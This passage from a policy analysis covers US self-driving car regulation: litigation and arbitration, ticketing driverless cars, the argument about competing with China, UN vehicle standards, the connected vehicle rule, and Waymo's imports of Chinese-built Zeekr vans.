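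If the man has a Waymo account, the company might try to send his case to arbitration too. Its terms cover disputes related to its "Services", defined to include its cars. A court could well decide that a pedestrian crossing the street was not using the service, but Cowan is careful to promise court access only to pedestrians without an account.

The Florida case that ended in a $243 million verdict against Tesla shows what a trial can make public. Smith writes that the victims could sue only because they were not Tesla customers. For years Tesla insisted that it did not have key data about the crash. It acknowledged having the data on its servers only after an independent expert recovered them from the car. An arbitrator might also have obtained the data, but the public might never have heard about it.

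Even without forced arbitration, companies could keep settlements secret. In 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, which no longer operates, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another car had hit her. Cruise settled with her on confidential terms.

Preemption could also affect the pedestrian's case. The 1966 law preserves lawsuits even when a car meets every federal standard, but the Supreme Court has allowed exceptions. The Court rejected a claim that a car should have had an airbag, because the federal standard let the manufacturer choose an automatic seatbelt instead. It later allowed a claim over a missing shoulder belt, although that standard also gave the manufacturer a choice, because preserving the choice was an important aim of the federal rule only in the airbag case.

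Suppose NHTSA someday lets companies detect pedestrians either with cameras alone or with cameras and lidar. If a Tesla then hit someone whom lidar would have detected, the victim's case could depend on why NHTSA had allowed the choice. The SELF DRIVE Act has its own clause preserving lawsuits, but Smith worries that the clause mentions only some of the relevant provisions. A company might argue that complying with the other provisions protects it from liability.

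### Tickets for a car with no driver

Local officials want to ticket self-driving car companies for moving violations "just as they would any other driver" (*Opening Statement of Professor Bryant Walker Smith*, 2026). In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo after an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket because there was no driver to name on it.

California has since changed its law so that, from July 2026, police can issue the company a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", which the company must pass on to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. The notice gives the department a record of violations to consider when it decides whether to restrict a company's permit, but it is not an ordinary fine. Texas has treated the owner of the ADS as the operator for traffic violations since 2017, and Austin's school bus tickets go to the car's registered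 owner in any case.

California's approach is probably more effective. A $300 ticket matters to most human drivers but hardly at all to Waymo, while losing freeway access made the company stop freeway service nationwide.

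## The argument that Chinese companies will fill the gap

The companies also told Congress that without a national law the United States could lose its lead in self-driving cars to China. Peña wrote that Chinese competitors would "fill the gap" and that other countries would follow their standards. Moravy added that China would become the century's dominant manufacturer of transportation. Medill on the Hill (2026) reported that Peters agreed and that Cruz said that if Congress failed to act, it would "simply push" innovation "elsewhere".

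The argument combines four claims: Chinese robotaxi companies are close behind or already ahead, the leading country will set the world's standards, the lack of a federal law slows American companies, and passing one would change the outcome.

### The Chinese fleets

The industry's own witnesses said the United States was ahead. Farrah called it "presently the global AV leader", and Peña wrote that the largest fleets after Waymo's were Chinese. The main Chinese companies are Baidu, an internet company that runs the Apollo Go robotaxi service, and two younger firms, Pony.ai and WeRide.

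The table's figures for Baidu's fleet, Pony.ai's rides and WeRide's countries come from Farrah in February 2026, though some of them date from earlier. The companies reported the other Chinese numbers in the fall of 2025.

| Company | Robotaxis | Rides per week | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | About 3,000 in February 2026; about 4,500 in late November | 400,000 in February; more than 500,000 in November | United States, with Singapore planned for 2028 |
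| Baidu (Apollo Go) | About 1,700 | 250,000 in October 2025 | China, with plans for the Middle East and Europe |
| Pony.ai | 961 in November 2025 | 26,000 | China, with plans abroad |
| WeRide | About 750 | Not given | Licenses in 5 countries; testing, research or service in more than 10 |

Baidu is close behind Waymo, having reached 250,000 rides a week about six months later. Pony.ai had about a fifteenth of Waymo's rides, but it was aiming for 3,000 cars by the end of 2026, so the gap has probably narrowed.

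Chinese companies have moved into more countries than Waymo has. Farrah, citing a Chinese state magazine, told the senators they were active in France, Spain, Switzerland, Luxembourg, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. But a presence in a country may mean only a few test vehicles, so their business abroad may be smaller than the list suggests.

Farrah cited a forecast that Chinese robotaxis will bring in $47 billion a year by 2035, up from $54 million in 2025. At the $31,000 per car he also cited, that would take about 1.5 million robotaxis. If the forecast is even roughly right, today's lead of a few thousand cars will not decide who is ahead in 2035.

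### Who writes vehicle standards

Many governments set vehicle standards together through a United Nations forum in Geneva. One of the forum's two main agreements, made in 1958, includes the European Union, Britain and Japan. Under that agreement, a national authority approves a type of vehicle or equipment before sale, and other members that apply the same regulation accept the approval. Neither the United States nor China belongs to the agreement.

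Both countries belong to the 1998 agreement, under which members adopt global technical regulations by consensus, so either country can block a regulation. A member that votes for a regulation must begin considering it at home but does not have to adopt it.

The forum prepared matching rules on automated driving for both agreements, and the United States voted for its version in June 2026. A regulation under the 1958 agreement normally takes effect just over six months after the forum adopts it, unless more than a fifth of the members object. On that timetable, the automated driving rules would apply from about January 2027. Each country would still decide whether and where driverless taxis may operate.

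Leading the car market has not given countries control of these standards in the past. American companies built most of the world's cars for much of the twentieth century, yet most countries follow UN rules rather than American ones. China has been the largest car market since 2009 and still has not joined the 1958 agreement.

Leading companies have some influence because their engineers bring data and proposals that other delegations lack. A country whose only experience is with Chinese robotaxis may also write local rules that favor those vehicles. But the United States already has a vote in Geneva without a national law on self-driving cars. It needs experts at NHTSA to use that vote well, so the staff losses Cantwell described threaten American influence more directly than the missing law does.

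### How far Waymo grew without a federal law

Farrah wrote that American companies were competing "with one hand tied behind their backs", but acknowledged that they had taken the lead without a federal framework. Waymo gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 400,000 by the February 2026 hearing.

Growth in rides has slowed. According to 凤凰网's *关税高达127.5%也划算！谷歌Waymo自动驾驶公司已买3200辆中国汽车* (2026), Waymo wanted to reach 1 million paid rides a week by the end of 2026, but in mid-November it was at little more than half that. A federal law might have allowed driverless service in New York and Boston, where state rules still require a driver, but it would not have fixed the software that drove into freeway construction zones and caused Waymo to lose its freeway service.

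Chinese companies also face rules that vary by city. The national government supports the industry and issues guidance, but cities have written much of the detailed law, including Shenzhen in 2022 and Wuhan and Beijing in 2025. Farrah himself described Chinese policy support as running "from the national to city level". Baidu has grown under these local rules, so the American patchwork of laws is probably not the decisive handicap.

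### What a US law could change abroad

Singapore's government, not Congress, decides whether Waymo may carry passengers there, and Reuters' *Waymo to bring autonomous ride-hailing to Singapore in 2028* (2026) reports that it is working with Waymo on a launch. Waymo's specialists will first drive the cars manually in 2027 to prepare the system for local roads and monsoon rain. In 2025, Singapore had already chosen services using technology from the Chinese companies WeRide and Pony.ai for one of its districts. It was willing to accept companies from both countries, and the lack of an American law did not keep Waymo out.

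A national law could still help indirectly. A larger home market would bring Waymo more revenue to spend on expansion, and foreign regulators might give weight to an American approval if NHTSA had examined the cars closely. A safety case that the company writes itself and hands over on request would give Singapore little basis for deciding whether to trust the company. Smith told the committee that "Brand America does have a serious credibility problem abroad", and that preempting the states would not solve it.

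Moravy compared the opportunity to the creation of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 1958, which he said gave American aircraft makers the framework to lead the world. American manufacturers were already strong by then; airlines had been flying the Douglas DC-3 since the 1930s. The FAA also approves each aircraft design before airlines can use it, and Tesla did not ask Congress to give NHTSA that power. The FAA's reputation has suffered when its oversight failed. After the second Boeing 737 Max crash in 2019, China grounded the plane two days before the United States did.

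### The connected vehicle rule

Chinese companies cannot fill the gap in the United States because federal rules already bar them from the market. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published the connected vehicle rule, *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025), in January 2025. Moreno credited the rule to President Trump, whose 2019 emergency order supplied the legal authority, but the department issued it in the last week of the Biden administration.

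The rule covers both software and hardware, according to Akin Gump's *Congress Introduces Legislation to Bolster Connected Vehicle Regulatory Regime* (2026), a law firm's summary. From model year 2027, nobody may import or sell a connected car if a company under Chinese or Russian control supplied the software that runs its ADS or wireless connection. From model year 2030, the rule also bars imports of Chinese and Russian connection hardware, such as cellular modems. Manufacturers start selling 2027 models in 2026, so Peña could tell the senators that the software ban began "this year".

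Under *15 C.F.R. § 791.304*, Chinese-controlled carmakers also may not sell completed connected vehicles in the United States or offer commercial services here with cars that have an ADS. These restrictions apply whatever technology the carmaker uses, so buying an American driving system would not exempt it.

Manufacturers may still import otherwise banned cars for display, testing or research, and the rule does not cover simple driver assistance such as automatic braking, as FBT Gibbons, another law firm, points out. The Commerce Department could also loosen the rule later. But as long as it stands, driverless taxis in the United States will not use a Chinese ADS, whether or not Congress passes a national law.

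The ban is based on national security rather than crash risk. In *Chris Miller Testimony* (Miller, 2026), the historian tells a congressional commission on China that cameras and lidar give self-driving companies an extraordinarily detailed and regularly updated picture of American streets. Peña told the committee that each Waymo carries about 29 cameras. A foreign government with access to thousands of such cars could learn a great deal from them.

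### Moreno's challenge over the Geely vans

Waymo warned about China while buying vehicles there. Its new van, the Ojai, comes from Zeekr, a brand of the Chinese car group Geely. Moreno told Peña, "It seems like you're getting in bed with China," and called the purchases "a very backdoor way" around the connected vehicle rule.

Peña replied that the vans have "no smarts, no connectivity". He said Waymo installs its American driving system in Arizona and shares no information with Geely. He argued that a stable supply of vehicles lets Waymo grow faster, which helps the United States keep its lead. Moreno called it "completely ridiculous" to claim that giving a Chinese company a market creates more American jobs.

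Earlier in the hearing, Peters had said he was glad that Waymo was moving away from its Chinese partnership. *Tesla and Waymo execs testify before Senate panel* reports that Peña did not correct him and answered only that Waymo uses "a variety of platforms". But imports of Waymo's Chinese-made Zeekr vans surged that year. Carscoops' *Google’s Waymo Is Paying 127.5% Tariffs To Fill Its Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) reports that more than 3,200 reached the United States between 2024 and August 2026, over 2,600 of them in 2026.

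### Whether the vans comply with the rule

Peña's answer is consistent with the most relevant parts of the rule. The federal regulation 15 C.F.R. § 791.303 bars imports of completed connected vehicles with Chinese-controlled driving or connection software, so that ban does not cover a van that arrives without either kind of software.

The restriction on Chinese-controlled carmakers is harder for Waymo to satisfy, because it applies even when all the technology is American. Zeekr would appear to break the rule if it fitted an American modem in its factory and sold Waymo a completed, connected 2027 van. But if Zeekr sells the van without a modem and Waymo connects it in Arizona, Zeekr has not sold a completed connected vehicle. The ban on driverless services does not stop Waymo either, since Waymo is not under Chinese control.

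Moreno was therefore right that the purchases bring Chinese-made vehicles into a market otherwise largely closed to them, but the rule seems to allow these purchases. The Commerce Department wrote the rule to control software and communications, not to keep out every Chinese chassis.

"No smarts" is an exaggeration, because an electric van needs computers to manage its battery, brakes and steering. The rule also exempts firmware, the basic software built into such parts. A Chinese brake controller without its own radio could not send data to Geely by itself, but it could still contain an accidental or deliberate fault that Waymo would have to find. Waymo has not explained publicly how it tests for such faults.

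The rule relies heavily on companies to check their own suppliers and to confirm, in declarations of conformity, that they have done so and have not knowingly broken the rule. *Washington blocked Polestar. So why are Chinese-built robotaxis on American streets?* (Fix, 2026) asked who was checking Waymo's assurances. Polestar also belongs to the Geely group, but it sells finished, connected cars to the public, which probably explains the different treatment. An independent inspection of a newly imported van would answer Fix's question better than another statement from Waymo.

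### The vans and Moreno's bill at the end of 2026

Waymo has a strong financial reason to keep buying the vans. Carscoops puts their declared value at about $38,000 each. A 127.5 percent tariff adds roughly $48,500 and Waymo's equipment another $25,000, for a total of about $111,500. That is little more than half the estimated $200,000 for one of its Jaguars, which are also out of production. Without the tariff, a finished van would cost about $63,000.

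Only "more than 100" vans were in service in August. By late November, Waymo's fleet included about 1,600 cars that did not use its older fifth-generation system. Most are probably Zeekr vans, though some may still be in testing.

Punjabi Jagran, an Indian newspaper, cited reports in October that Waymo could import about 5,100 vans by the end of the year. Those vans and the 2,895 older cars would total almost exactly the 8,000 vehicles that Waymo reportedly wanted by then, so its expansion plan seems to have depended mostly on the Chinese vans. Waymo is unlikely to have them all in service in time. Waymo also has an agreement with Hyundai for cars built in Georgia, which could eventually reduce its dependence on the vans.

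In April, Moreno and Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the Connected Vehicle Security Act. As introduced, it would ban connected vehicles made or designed in China, and those from any manufacturer more than 15 percent Chinese-owned, from January 1, 2027. The minimum penalty of $1.5 million per violation is about 40 times the declared value of a Waymo van. Waymo might argue that its vans become connected vehicles only in Arizona, but that defense would be risky because Moreno names Geely as a threat in *Connected Vehicle Security Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Bernie Moreno, 2026).

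The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill unanimously on July 22, according to *Slotkin, Moreno Bill to Protect National & Economic Security from Chinese Vehicles* (2026), from Senator Elissa Slotkin's office. The committee had heard Waymo's warnings about China, and it moved faster against Chinese vehicles than on the national law Waymo wanted. General Motors, Honda and the United Auto Workers praised the vote in *Moreno, Slotkin Win Broad Support to Defend American Auto Industry* (2026), from Senator Bernie Moreno's office. The carmakers have a commercial interest in keeping Chinese rivals out, and the union opposes exceptions for any company. The bill does not appear to have become law by early December.

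### Industrial policy and road safety

Competition with China is a reasonable argument for industrial policy, the use of government power to help chosen industries grow. Congress may want American companies to earn the profits from robotaxis and American workers to build them. Peña cited an estimate that every 1,000 self-driving cars require 190 jobs, half of them in development and production. By that estimate, 3,200 vans require about 300 such jobs, some of them in China. A law that helped Waymo expand would not by itself move the Chinese jobs to Michigan or Ohio.

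The argument is not evidence that the cars are safe. A robotaxi that drives past a loading school bus is equally dangerous whether its software comes from California or Beijing. If Baidu's cars turned out to be safer than human drivers, the connected vehicle rule would even lead to more American deaths, which Congress might accept for the sake of national security.

A country also doesn't need to lead in robotaxis to have safer roads. Smith told the senators that driving is twice as deadly in the United States as in Canada or Australia, and that those countries "aren't hiding some vast secret fleet of AVs". Their record weakens the claim that Americans must win a technological race to be safe, though it is no reason to reject robotaxis, which could reduce deaths further.

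Hurrying to stay ahead of China could also backfire. Cruise, once Waymo's main American rival, lost its California driverless permit in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business 14 months later, after spending more than $10 billion on it. The safety failure and Cruise's handling of it damaged the company more than any Chinese robotaxi fleet had.
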